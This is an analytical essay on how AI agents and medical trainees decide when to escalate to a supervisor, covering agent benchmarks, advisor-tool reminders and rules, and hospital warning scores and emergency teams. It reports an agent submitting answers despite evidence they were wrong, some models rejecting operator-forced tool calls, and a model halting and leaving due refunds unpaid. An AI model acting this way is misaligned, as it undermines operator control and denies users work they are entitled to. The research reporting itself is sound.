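The closest thing to a missed-call rate for AI agents comes from Trinh and colleagues, who hid necessary facts from agents and gave them a tool for asking about those facts. The table uses their figures to show the share of gaps that an agent never closed (one minus recall) and the share of its questions that addressed no gap (one minus precision).

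| Model | Gaps missed, database tasks | Off-target questions, database tasks | Gaps missed, programming tasks | Off-target questions, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

All four models missed most of the gaps in programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know ordinary programming practice so well that they fill a gap with a common solution and carry on. The best result overall was Claude's 57.5% on database tasks, measured by Ask-F1, the benchmark's combination of recall and precision.

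Most of the gaps become visible only after work begins. Claude closed 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to base its questions on the task description alone. The figures for missed gaps are probably slightly too high, because in a separate check the model playing the colleague wrongly rejected about 9% of good questions.

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify the failures. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so they hardly used the option to ask. Claude sometimes noticed. In 8 of 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, instead of asking for help. The sample is tiny, but in these runs Claude seemed more like a medical resident who has doubts and doesn't phone a supervisor than one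 who sees no problem.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Trinh and colleagues' public ranking with a score of about 80, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 38. The score appears to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Opus 4.6 solved only 24% in the original paper, so the test conditions have probably changed, and scores in the ranking are best compared only with each other.

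An agent can score 77% and still miss many calls. Suppose each task has four gaps, and the agent has a 79% chance of closing each one, independently of the others. It closes all four in 39% of attempts, since 0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39. The chance that at least one of three attempts closes them all is 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%. So the agent could reach that score while missing, on average, about one gap in five per attempt. An operator who runs each task once would see many more failures than the ranking suggests.

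These figures cover only cases where the agent lacked information. Trinh and colleagues created those cases by leaving gaps in the tasks, but a lack of ability can't be built into a task the same way, because whether a bug is too hard depends on the model trying to fix it. A model that asks what "quick" means may still press on with a repair it can't do. For cases where the agent lacks ability, Kaddour and colleagues' estimates show only what a rule based on stated confidence would miss, not whether an agent that could call for help would do so.

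### How often agents stop and users step in

Data from real use cover far more work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary of the research by the software company Cosmic AI, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

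New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which those who approve every step rarely need to do, so the rise doesn't mean that Claude missed more calls with experienced users.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a very different balance in sessions that programmers chose to share publicly. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

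Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. It may be lower than Anthropic's partly because the two studies count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a tool Claude uses to offer the user a set of options, whereas Anthropic had Claude sort its stops by their apparent purpose, which could include questions written as ordinary text. The users differ too, since about 16% of the shared sessions come from the company that makes the recording software. The apparent rates for the same product differ fivefold, so neither deserves much weight.

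Even an exact count of an agent's questions wouldn't give its rate of missed calls. Suppose two agents each ask for help in 5% of turns. The first needs help in exactly those turns, so it misses nothing. The second needs help in 20% of turns but asks in a different 5%, so it misses every needed call and all its questions are unnecessary. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

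Interruptions are no better as a measure of missed calls. In Anthropic's data, users made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, which may well point to a missed call. But 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Missed calls also go uncounted when the user isn't watching or can't recognise the mistake.

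Some cases of user pushback are clearer candidates for missed calls. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, an agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation, even after the user had corrected it. Other cases are less clear, because a user may reject working code over a matter of taste. The data also exclude sessions that users gave up on without ever saving the work, so some of the worst failures are missing.

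Claude Code has a mode in which it writes a plan before changing any code. The tool call that ends this mode makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users evidently step in when they can see the agent's plan and the agent hasn't yet acted on it.

### What would give a rate of missed calls

To count missed calls, an operator has to know which tasks the subordinate would have failed alone. With agents, the operator can find out by running the same tasks without help. Suppose an executor tries 100 programming tasks five times each. It fails 40 of them every time, solves 50 every time, and gets mixed results on the other 10. The operator then runs the tasks again with an advisor available. If the executor calls the advisor on 15 of the 40 tasks it always failed, it has missed 25 of 40 needed calls, or 62.5%. If it also calls on 10 of the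 50 tasks it always solved, it has made an unneeded call on 20% of them. The 10 tasks with mixed results are harder to classify, so the operator has to run them more times or estimate the probability that each needs a call instead of labeling it yes or no.

Some of the 25 missed calls may not have mattered, because the advisor might have failed too. The operator can check by saving each run at several points and bringing in the advisor at each one. If the advisor rescues 24 of the 40 tasks from the start, 18 from halfway and 10 from three quarters of the way through, waiting until halfway loses six tasks and waiting until three quarters loses 14. These results would also separate late calls from missed ones.

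DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have a simpler version of the data needed, for single decisions. Their models made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate, so acting on a wrong prediction is a missed call, and escalating a correct one is an unneeded call.

Work for real users is harder to repeat, but the records could still be more informative. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by whether they succeeded and whether they showed signs of trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts. It didn't count Claude's questions. If it had recorded whether Claude asked for help before or after the first sign of trouble, people could check the sessions that failed without a question for missed calls.

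They would also have to consider whom the agent could have asked. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novice users ended in a success that could be confirmed from the record, compared with 15% of those with experts. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work and its estimated value, but experts may still have brought different problems. Asking a novice may be less likely to save the work than asking an expert.

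## Rules, reminders and training that change when subordinates call

In the late 2000s, four Harvard teaching hospitals sharply reduced how often surgical residents failed to call attendings when they should have. The hospitals gave residents a list of events to report and told attendings to expect the calls. They didn't rely on residents becoming better judges of their own limits.

### A list of events that residents must report

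The hospitals began with an audit, *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009). Researchers picked surgical services at random and asked residents about critical events, such as cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. The attending never heard about 26 of the 80 events (33%).

Unfriendly attendings don't seem to explain this, since residents said every attending they contacted was receptive. But in 61 of the 80 events (76%), residents thought the patient would be safe without a call. They must have reported at least 35 of those 61 anyway, because only 26 of the 80 went unreported.

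When residents talked to the attending, the conversation changed the patient's care in 18 of 54 cases. This doesn't prove that residents misjudged when they needed help, because they thought a call was necessary in 19 events, and all 18 changes could have come from those. Some changes may also have happened because two competent doctors preferred different treatments.

The chiefs of surgery then agreed on a set of triggers, which residents received on a pocket card. According to MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, the triggers included admission, discharge, unplanned intubation, a new abnormal heart rhythm and an unplanned blood transfusion. A surgeon quoted in Landro's *A Better Safety Net for Young Doctors* (2016) said that an event that sounds routine, such as a transfusion, can be an early sign of complications.

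Most items on the card are checkpoint rules, but others depend on judgement. CRICO (2021), the hospitals' insurer, lists a situation that "feels more complicated than the trainee can manage" and a request from staff or the patient to contact the surgeon. It also sets a time limit for reporting critical changes, generally an hour after evaluating the patient. The main message of CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm* is that a resident who has to check the card should call, so even doubt about whether a rule applies is a reason to call.

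Arriaga, Elbardissi, Regenbogen and colleagues (2011) reported in *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns* that after the change, only 1 of 47 critical events (2%) failed to reach an attending, down from 33%. With so few events, the true share could plausibly be as high as 11%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. On weekends, the share of patients whom no attending had seen for more than 24 hours also fell, from 61% to 33%.

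The card's own contribution is harder to judge because there was no comparison group and the hospitals changed several things at once. They adopted new policies, taught residents about them and sent periodic reminders. The chiefs also told attendings to take the calls and, in the words of Atul Gawande, who led the research, "not bite anybody's head off". Residents who saw no difficulty now had a rule to follow, and those who feared looking weak had an excuse to call, but the results don't show which mattered more.

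The audits may also overstate the policy's effect. If residents supplied the information both times, those who had broken the new rule might have been reluctant to say so. The audits tracked the kinds of event on the card, so they can't show whether residents also called more often about problems that weren't on it. *Nighthawk*, a later programme for night shifts, is also hard to interpret because it combined a list of compulsory calls with a night supervisor who reviewed about 15 interns' plans a night.

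Arriaga and colleagues again found that contact with an attending changed care in about a third of cases. At that rate, calling an attending about the 26 events that went unreported in the first audit would have changed care for about nine patients. The true number may be lower, since residents probably skipped the calls that seemed least useful.

The same fraction roughly indicates when such a rule is worthwhile. If every change corrects an error, residents acting alone would be right two-thirds of the time, and by the threshold formula they should call whenever an error is more than three times as bad as a call. It is easy to accept that an unplanned intubation meets this condition, but less clear that every discharge does.

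Some calls will turn out to be unnecessary. Landro describes a new surgical resident who saw a scan report suggesting free air in a patient's abdomen, a possible sign of a perforated organ. The chief resident was briefly unavailable, so the resident paged the attending directly. It was a false alarm, but without the page, a patient with a real perforation might have waited an hour or two. The resident made the right decision with the information available.

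### Agreeing the terms of a call in advance

An attending can also set terms for calls at the start of a shift. To learn what those terms should be, Farnan, Johnson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 44 attendings and 46 residents at the University of Chicago for *Strategies for Effective On-Call Supervision for Internal Medicine Residents*. They summarized the answers in two acronyms.

Under SUPERB, attendings should set expectations for when to be notified, treat uncertainty as a time for contact, plan communication, be easily available, reassure residents, and balance supervision with autonomy. SAFETY lists when residents should call: early, for active clinical decisions, when they feel uncertain, for end-of-life or legal matters, when a patient moves between places of care, and when they need help with the hospital's hierarchy.

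Residents and attendings emphasised different parts of this advice:

| Theme | Residents who raised it (of 46) | Attendings who raised it (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure residents that they can call | 35 | 15 |
| Set expectations for when to call | 26 | 15 |
| Plan a time to talk | 11 | 25 |
| Seek the attending's input early | 9 | 19 |

Residents most wanted to hear that a call wouldn't count against them. That reassurance may make the night more pleasant without leading to many more calls, since general offers of help made little difference in Loo and colleagues' survey.

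Planned conversations depend less on the resident's judgement about when to call. One attending in Farnan and colleagues' study told residents to call if they needed anything and otherwise to expect a page between 9 and 10 pm. A resident who has missed a problem will still have to describe the patient then, which gives the attending a chance to notice the problem. A planned conversation can't catch problems that develop after it, such as a patient deteriorating at 2 am.

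Farnan and colleagues tested only whether the acronyms helped people remember the advice, and found that they did. They left any effect on patients to future research. The study is good evidence of what doctors at one hospital wanted from supervision, but it doesn't show whether SUPERB/SAFETY affects when residents call. Half of the SAFETY list also depends on residents recognising that they are uncertain or that a decision is difficult, so it won't help much with confident mistakes.

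### A stronger model on call

According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor only decides when to consult the advisor and sends an empty request. Anthropic's server then gives the advisor the whole conversation so far, including the instructions, the tool results and what the executor has just written. The advisor has no tools of its own. It writes back a plan or a correction, usually of 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor carries on.

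Unlike a resident, the executor doesn't have to explain the case or justify calling, so the remaining problem is almost entirely when to call.

When Anthropic launched the tool in April 2026, it published results for two executors with Claude Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software faults in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the advisor and cost 11.9% less per task.

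According to Anthropic, adding an expensive advisor can save money because good advice can reduce the number of steps the executor needs. But the two Sonnet runs also had different settings: Sonnet alone could reason at length before answering, whereas Sonnet with the advisor had this feature turned off and received a prompt about using the advisor. These differences may account for some of the saving, and perhaps some of the gain.

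A newer pairing uses Sonnet 5 as the executor and Claude Fable 5 as the advisor. Sonnet consulted Fable roughly once per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that on SWE-bench Pro the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance at 63% of its cost. By those figures, each solved task costs nearly a third less than with Fable 5 alone.

These comparisons show that access to an advisor helps, but not that the executor asks for advice at good moments. To show that, Anthropic would need a comparison with randomly timed advice, like the one Sowietzki and colleagues ran.

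### Reminders to call

According to Anthropic, executors by default tend to call their supervisors too rarely in some kinds of work, particularly coding. The company's documentation describes several attempts to correct this.

The simplest method is a reminder. If the executor hasn't consulted the advisor in its first turn, the operator's program adds a short message before the second. The message points this out and suggests calling now if the task involves a non-obvious design decision or a possible failure that the executor hasn't ruled out.

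The reminder nominally leaves the decision to the executor, but Haiku 4.5 called the advisor immediately in 98% of reminded attempts, and Sonnet did so in 74%. It seems unlikely that the models had just identified a difficult decision in so many cases. They appear to have treated the reminder as an instruction.

The table shows how the reminder and two stricter prompts changed the share of tasks that executors completed correctly.

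| Change | Executor and work | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder before the second turn | Haiku 4.5, internal evaluation | about +7 |
| Reminder before the second turn | Sonnet | none measurable |
| Reminder before the second turn | Opus | slightly negative |
| Reminder before the second turn | Work where the first call usually came at turn 7 or later | −3 to −4 |
| Prompt requiring a call before the first edit | Haiku 4.5, coding | about +7.5 |
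| Prompt requiring a call before the first edit | Haiku 4.5, browsing | about −4 |
| Similar rule | Opus, tasks on which it called too rarely | about +7 to +10 |
| Similar rule | Opus, mixed work | roughly none |

Sonnet's is the most informative of the reminder results. When reminded, it called at once in most attempts. The reminder clearly changed its behaviour but didn't improve its results. An operator who counted only calls would have judged the reminder a success.

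Timing probably explains part of this. Anthropic warns that an early call can come before the executor has read the problem or gathered any context. The advisor then has little to work with, and the call can displace a later, more useful one. This fits the loss of three to four points on work where executors normally waited until turn 7 or later. That work may have differed in other ways too, but Anthropic's advice is still sensible. It recommends finding out when the executor usually makes its first call and not sending a reminder before then.

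Anthropic says the best time for a first call in coding is after the executor has read a few files and before it has settled on an approach. On difficult tasks, it also recommends a call near the end, once the record contains the finished changes and test results. Shaikh's model of waiting leads to much the same conclusion about the first call.

### A rule before the first edit

Anthropic's stricter prompt for Haiku has a checkpoint rule that requires the executor to consult the advisor before first writing a file, editing one or running a command that changes anything. The rule applies even to one-line edits and, according to the prompt, doesn't depend on a judgement of difficulty.

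A rule that makes an executor consult its advisor before editing code applies even when the executor doesn't think it needs help. An agent that has confidently blamed the wrong function for a bug still has to stop before rewriting that function, which gives the advisor a chance to disagree while the code is unchanged.

But an agent that has correctly found a spelling mistake must stop too. The advisor will usually agree with the correction, so stopping only wastes money. If the advice is wrong, though, the executor may abandon a correct answer, as Friedman warned doctors might.

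That may be why the prompt lowered Haiku's accuracy on browsing. The advisor can't search the web, so if Haiku calls early, the advisor can only suggest where to look or what the answer might be. The prompt also tells Haiku to give the advice serious weight, so a plausible but wrong suggestion could misdirect the search. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the drop, so this is a guess.

The same rule can help one executor and do nothing for another. Suppose two executors would each fail 40 of 100 tasks alone, and advice rescues half of the tasks an executor would otherwise fail but spoils 5% of those it would otherwise solve. The first executor already calls for advice on 15 of the 40 tasks it would fail, and on none of the others. A rule that forces it to call on every task adds 25 needed calls, which rescue 12.5 tasks on average, and 60 unneeded calls, which spoil three, for a net gain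 of 9.5 tasks.

The second executor already judges well when to call, calling on 35 of the 40 tasks where it needs help. The same rule therefore adds only five needed calls, which rescue 2.5 tasks, while the 60 unneeded calls still spoil three. The executor makes 65 extra calls and completes half a task fewer overall.

Anthropic's results for Opus resemble a mixture of these two cases. The rule raised Opus's success on tasks where it had been calling too rarely, but caused unneeded calls on tasks whose first action needed no planning. Across mixed work, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Anthropic therefore recommends the rule for Opus only if an operator has seen it skip calls that would have helped.

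If the prompt raises Haiku's accuracy by 7.5 points on coding tasks and lowers it by 4 on browsing tasks, it improves overall accuracy when coding makes up more than about 35% of the work. This ignores the cost of the calls. An operator who can tell the two kinds of task apart would do better to use the prompt only for coding.

These are internal tests, and the prompt contains much more than the rule. It also tells Haiku to call when it is stuck, is considering a change of approach or thinks it has finished. Any of these instructions could account for some of the effect. Anthropic added the exemption for commands that only read files after its measurements, so nobody knows exactly how well the current wording performs.

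The Harvard card is more selective than the rule for Haiku. Almost every coding task involves an edit, but most of a resident's decisions don't involve an intubation or a transfer to intensive care. The surgeons chose events they particularly wanted to be involved in. A similar list for a coding agent might include deleting data or changing how users log in, and leave out ordinary edits. The agent would make fewer unneeded calls, but the list wouldn't prompt it to call about a subtle bug in ordinary code.

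### Making the rule stick

A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The advisor tool also lets an operator's program force a call on a particular request, so that call doesn't depend on the model following a rule. However, some of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject forced tool calls when they act as executors. Anthropic advises using the reminder for these models. An operator who wants certainty could still write a program that stops the agent before an edit and separately sends the record to a stronger model.

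Rules written for older models can also become unnecessary. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, lists mandatory procedures among the instructions that newer Claude models often don't need. In one test, Anthropic made six versions of a customer support prompt, each with one outdated or badly written instruction added. Cleaning up the prompts reduced Opus 5.5's costs by 9% and raised its accuracy by about two percentage points.

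None of the six versions concerned the advisor tool, so this isn't direct evidence against a rule for calling it. But in one similar case, where a prompt's rules about refunds contradicted each other, Opus 5.5 stopped to ask for the customer's confirmation and left four due refunds unpaid. Models that follow instructions more literally may follow a careless escalation rule more literally. For the same reason, Anthropic advises against using the reminder if the prompt already tells the executor to save the advisor for genuine uncertainty.

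All the Haiku measurements come from version 4.5, but the tool now accepts Haiku 5.5 as an executor. A newer model may call at better times without help, and the old rule would then mostly add unneeded calls. Operators would have to repeat the comparison each time they changed the executor, and probably when they changed the advisor too.

### A progress check at every step

A system can also leave the judgement to the subordinate but make it judge regularly. *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small and a large model. The large model starts the task and plans the strategy, then the small model takes over. At every step, the model in control must write a short assessment of whether the latest steps have brought it closer to the goal, followed by true or false.

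If the small model answers false, the large model takes control for a limited number of steps. Repeated failures lengthen its turn. With l as the number of consecutive assessments that found no progress, the limit is

min(B_max, 2 + 2 × l)

where B_max is a fixed maximum. One such assessment gives the large model up to four steps, and two in a row give it up to six. Control returns to the small model when the steps run out or progress resumes.

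The small model answers a question about its progress, and a program uses the answer to decide whether to call for help. This removes one possible cause of missed calls, which is that an agent working on a task may never check whether it should call.

Gao and colleagues tested the method in two existing agent systems, DDV2 and WebSailor, on 289 Chinese web research questions. They also tried switching between the models at random.

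| System | Small model alone | Random switching | AgentCollab | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDV2 | 18.3% | 22.3% | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| WebSailor | 14.2% | 14.9% | 22.5% | 25.5% |

In DDV2, AgentCollab was almost as accurate as the large model and finished 1.36 times as fast. It also did far better than random switching, which suggests that the assessments identified useful moments to hand over. Some of the advantage may come from the large model planning the task at the start, which random switching didn't guarantee.

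The large model was also used often. In DDV2, control switched between models at about 45% of the transitions from one step to the next. With around 20 steps per question, that is eight or nine switches, so the large model took over at least four times. A person who received that many calls per task would be doing a large part of the work.

Checking progress less often seems to reduce accuracy. When Gao and colleagues checked every five steps instead of every step, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.8% in DDV2 and from 22.5% to 19.4% in WebSailor. These drops are only six and nine questions, so chance could explain some of the difference. But accuracy fell in both systems when checks came every three steps and fell further when they came every five, as one would expect if late calls gave the small model more time to pursue a wrong lead. Checking less often made the systems only slightly faster.

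This success is surprising because, in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, estimates made partway through a task mostly failed to separate good runs from bad ones. But those estimates were about whether the agent would eventually succeed, while Gao and colleagues asked whether the last few steps had achieved anything, which a model can often answer by checking whether a search found something new.

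Frequent checks also give the model several chances to notice the same problem. The agents wrongly reported progress about 3% of the time in DDV2 and 7% in WebSailor, but corrected more than 95% of these mistakes at the next step.

Local progress is still a limited guide to success, because an agent can make steady progress towards the wrong answer, for example by finding many documents about the wrong person. Even in DDV2, AgentCollab and the large model alone each got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Failed runs also tended to rely more on the large model than successful ones. Many of those handovers were probably needed but didn't help, because the question was too hard for both models.

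### Training the habit

An operator has to adjust prompts and reminders for each model and kind of work. Training could instead teach the executor when to escalate. Encouragingly, the effects of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuning on stated costs carried over to a new kind of decision, but an executor in the middle of a task also has to find the right moment to decide whether to escalate.

A developer might reward the executor for completing the task and deduct a penalty for each call. Suppose the executor solves 30% of its tasks alone. A call at the start raises this to 50%, a call after it has read the relevant files raises it to 65%, and a call after a long period on a wrong approach raises it to 40%. If the penalty is equivalent to 10 percentage points, the net gains over working alone are 10, 25 and 0 points.

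If an executor happened to try early calls first and they helped, it might settle into calling at the start of every task and seldom try calling later, at the better moment. The developer could show it which calls were better timed by trying the advisor at several saved points in the same run, but would have to rerun the rest of the task from each one.

An executor trained only on hard coding problems could learn to call the advisor before every edit, because nearly every call would help. It would also need easy tasks to learn when not to call. Haiku's opposite results on coding and browsing suggest that it would need training on more than one kind of work, too.

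The developer would have to test the executor on tasks left out of training to find out whether it had learned something general. Changing the advisor would also be a useful test. If the executor still calls just as often when the new advisor is hardly better than itself, it has learned a routine that suited the old advisor.

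## Hospital alarms and closer supervision that do not wait for a call

Harvard's card of reportable events still relied on a resident to notice the event and call. Hospitals have also tried using the patient's measurements to trigger the call, and putting a senior doctor in the room so that nobody has to call. Researchers have tested several of these schemes in randomised trials, with mostly disappointing results. This evidence is better than most of what we have on persuading juniors to call.

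### Turning vital signs into a call

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) as their standard way of spotting patients who are getting worse, according to *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025). A nurse measures six signs, gives each up to three points, and adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The points below come from the Royal College of Nursing's reference card, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for adults*.

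| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
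| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Here is how the score might develop over one evening for a hypothetical patient with a chest infection, with the points in brackets:

| Sign | 6 pm | 10 pm | 11 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
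| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (0) | 112 (0) | 104 (1) |
| Pulse | 96 (1) | 104 (1) | 112 (2) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.8 (0) | 38.4 (1) | 38.4 (1) |
| **Total** | **2** | **5** | **9** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) lists the required responses. At 6 pm, with a total between 1 and 4, the nurse decides whether to call anyone and measures the signs again in four to six hours. At 10 pm, the total has reached 5, so the nurse must tell the medical team at once, ask for an urgent assessment and repeat the measurements every hour. A total of 7 or more is an emergency, so at 11 pm the nurse must inform a doctor who is at least a specialist registrar (a senior trainee). A team with critical care skills then assesses the patient and considers a move to intensive care.

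No single reading at 11 pm is extreme, so someone who looked at them one at a time might not worry. The oxygen saturation hasn't changed since 10 pm, but it now takes extra oxygen to keep it there. The score adds two points for the extra oxygen, so it reflects the decline even though the saturation is steady.

The score can rise only when somebody takes the measurements. If this patient had started to deteriorate at half past six, the score would have stayed at 2 until the next round at 10 pm.

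An alarm's designers also have to decide how many calls are too many. The first version of NEWS treated three points for any single sign as seriously as a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) dropped this rule because an analysis of a large set of patient records found that it would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 calls a year for totals of 5 or more, and 100 of them find a patient in serious trouble. The old rule would add 400 calls and find three more such patients, which is about 133 calls for each, compared with ten under the main rule.

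The new version also has a second oxygen scale for patients with chronic lung disease whose usual readings are low. Nurses disregard warning scores for this group, among others. A saturation of 89% without extra oxygen scores three points on the ordinary scale and none on the second. Other patients whose normal readings are unusual can still set off the alarm when their condition has not changed.

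### Emergency teams and the MERIT trial

A score is useful only if someone who can help responds to it. Difonzo traces the first medical emergency team to Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989. Hospitals already had teams that responded to cardiac arrests, but the new team was meant to arrive before the heart stopped. Members of these teams usually come from intensive care or the emergency department. They may advise the ward's own doctors, or take over by starting treatment themselves or moving the patient to intensive care.

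*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen, Cretikos and colleagues, 2005) reported MERIT, the first large randomised trial of these teams. The researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurement, the hospitals with teams spent four months teaching staff when to call, and printed the criteria on posters and identity badges. The researchers then counted adverse events for six months.

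| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without teams | Hospitals with teams |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Any of these three events | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls almost tripled, but chance could explain every difference in the events the teams were supposed to prevent.

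One reason is that, as mentioned earlier, staff called for only 30% of eligible patients before they went to intensive care. If a timely call prevented 30% of adverse events, and staff called for 30% of the patients heading for one, the total would fall by only 9%. MERIT was too small to detect that. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) explain in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* that Hillman and colleagues had planned to detect a 30% fall and thought 18 hospitals would be enough. But adverse events were rarer and hospitals more varied than expected, so detecting a fall of that size would have required more than 100 hospitals.

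The criteria were also cruder than NEWS2. Staff were to call if a patient had a breathing rate above 36, a pulse above 140 or a systolic pressure below 90, among other things, or if they were seriously worried. The patient in the example above wouldn't have met any of the numerical criteria at 11 pm, despite a NEWS2 total of 9.

The control hospitals improved. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* reports that, across both groups, cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions between the baseline and study periods, and unexpected deaths fell from 1.63 to 1.11. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) shows that arrests fell in nine of the 11 control hospitals and in seven of the 12 with teams.

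It isn't clear why. The control hospitals had agreed to leave their cardiac arrest teams as they were, and nobody publicised the trial there. Chrysochoou and Gunn suggest that staff may have read about emergency teams anyway, or that the existing arrest teams already did some of the same work. If so, MERIT compared formal teams with informal ones, and the difference it measured understates what a team can do.

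It is also odd to count unplanned admission to intensive care as a failure, because an emergency team that finds a patient in trouble may be right to send them there. These admissions were by far the most common of the three events, so good escalation could have made the hospitals with teams look worse.

Later analyses of the same data are more favourable to the teams. In the two team hospitals with the highest baseline rates of adverse events, the rates fell from 15.4 to 5.9 and from 19.8 to 12.4 per 1,000 admissions. Chen, Flabouris and colleagues found that team hospitals that started out worse tended to improve more. Luck could explain some of this, because a hospital that has had two bad months will often do better in the next six whatever it does. But the worst control hospital didn't improve (14.4 to 15.0), so luck may not be the whole explanation.

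Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, looked at the share of emergency calls that came early, before any cardiac arrest or death. For each extra 10% of calls that were early, hospitals had about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and about one fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. This is weaker evidence for early calls than it appears, because calls for arrests count towards the total, so having fewer arrests automatically raises the early share. A hospital with 100 early calls and 50 calls for arrests has an early share of 67%. If the number of arrests halves by chance, the share rises to 80% even though staff called no earlier.

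Perhaps MERIT's hospitals didn't use their teams enough. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower long-term mortality at a hospital that made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate, after a year of preparation compared with MERIT's four months. The study covered only one hospital and a different group of patients, so it can't establish whether low use explains MERIT's result.

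### An alarm sent to the ward

In MERIT, a nurse or doctor still had to notice the abnormal reading, recall the criteria and make the call. A computer can do the first two. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes an alarm built for eight general medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. The alarm used 36 kinds of data from patients' electronic records, including vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, to predict who would need intensive care.

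The researchers matched the wards in pairs with similar alarm rates and randomly chose one ward from each pair. On the four chosen wards, the alarm paged the charge nurse, who runs the shift. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and then phone the responsible doctor, or the emergency team if the patient already looked very ill. On the other four wards, the computer recorded its alarms but sent them to nobody.

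The alarms identified patients at higher risk. About 15% of patients with an alarm later went to intensive care, compared with 3% of the rest. The alarm came a median of 25.5 hours before the transfer, which should have been plenty of time to act. But deaths and transfers to intensive care were no less common on the wards that received the alarms. Among patients with alarms, 11% died on those wards and 10% on the wards that didn't receive them, while 16% and 14% went to intensive care.

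Bailey and colleagues suspect that the alarm prompted too little action. It relied on nurses to make phone calls and was not tied to a particular treatment. A charge nurse who passes on an alarm has to persuade a doctor to come, just as nurses already had to when a patient's warning score was high.

### Why most alarms are false

The alarm in St Louis was fairly accurate. It sounded for 41.1% of the patients who went to intensive care and stayed silent for 89.6% of those who didn't. But its false alarms far outnumbered its correct ones, because only 870 of the 20,031 patients, or 4.3%, went to intensive care.

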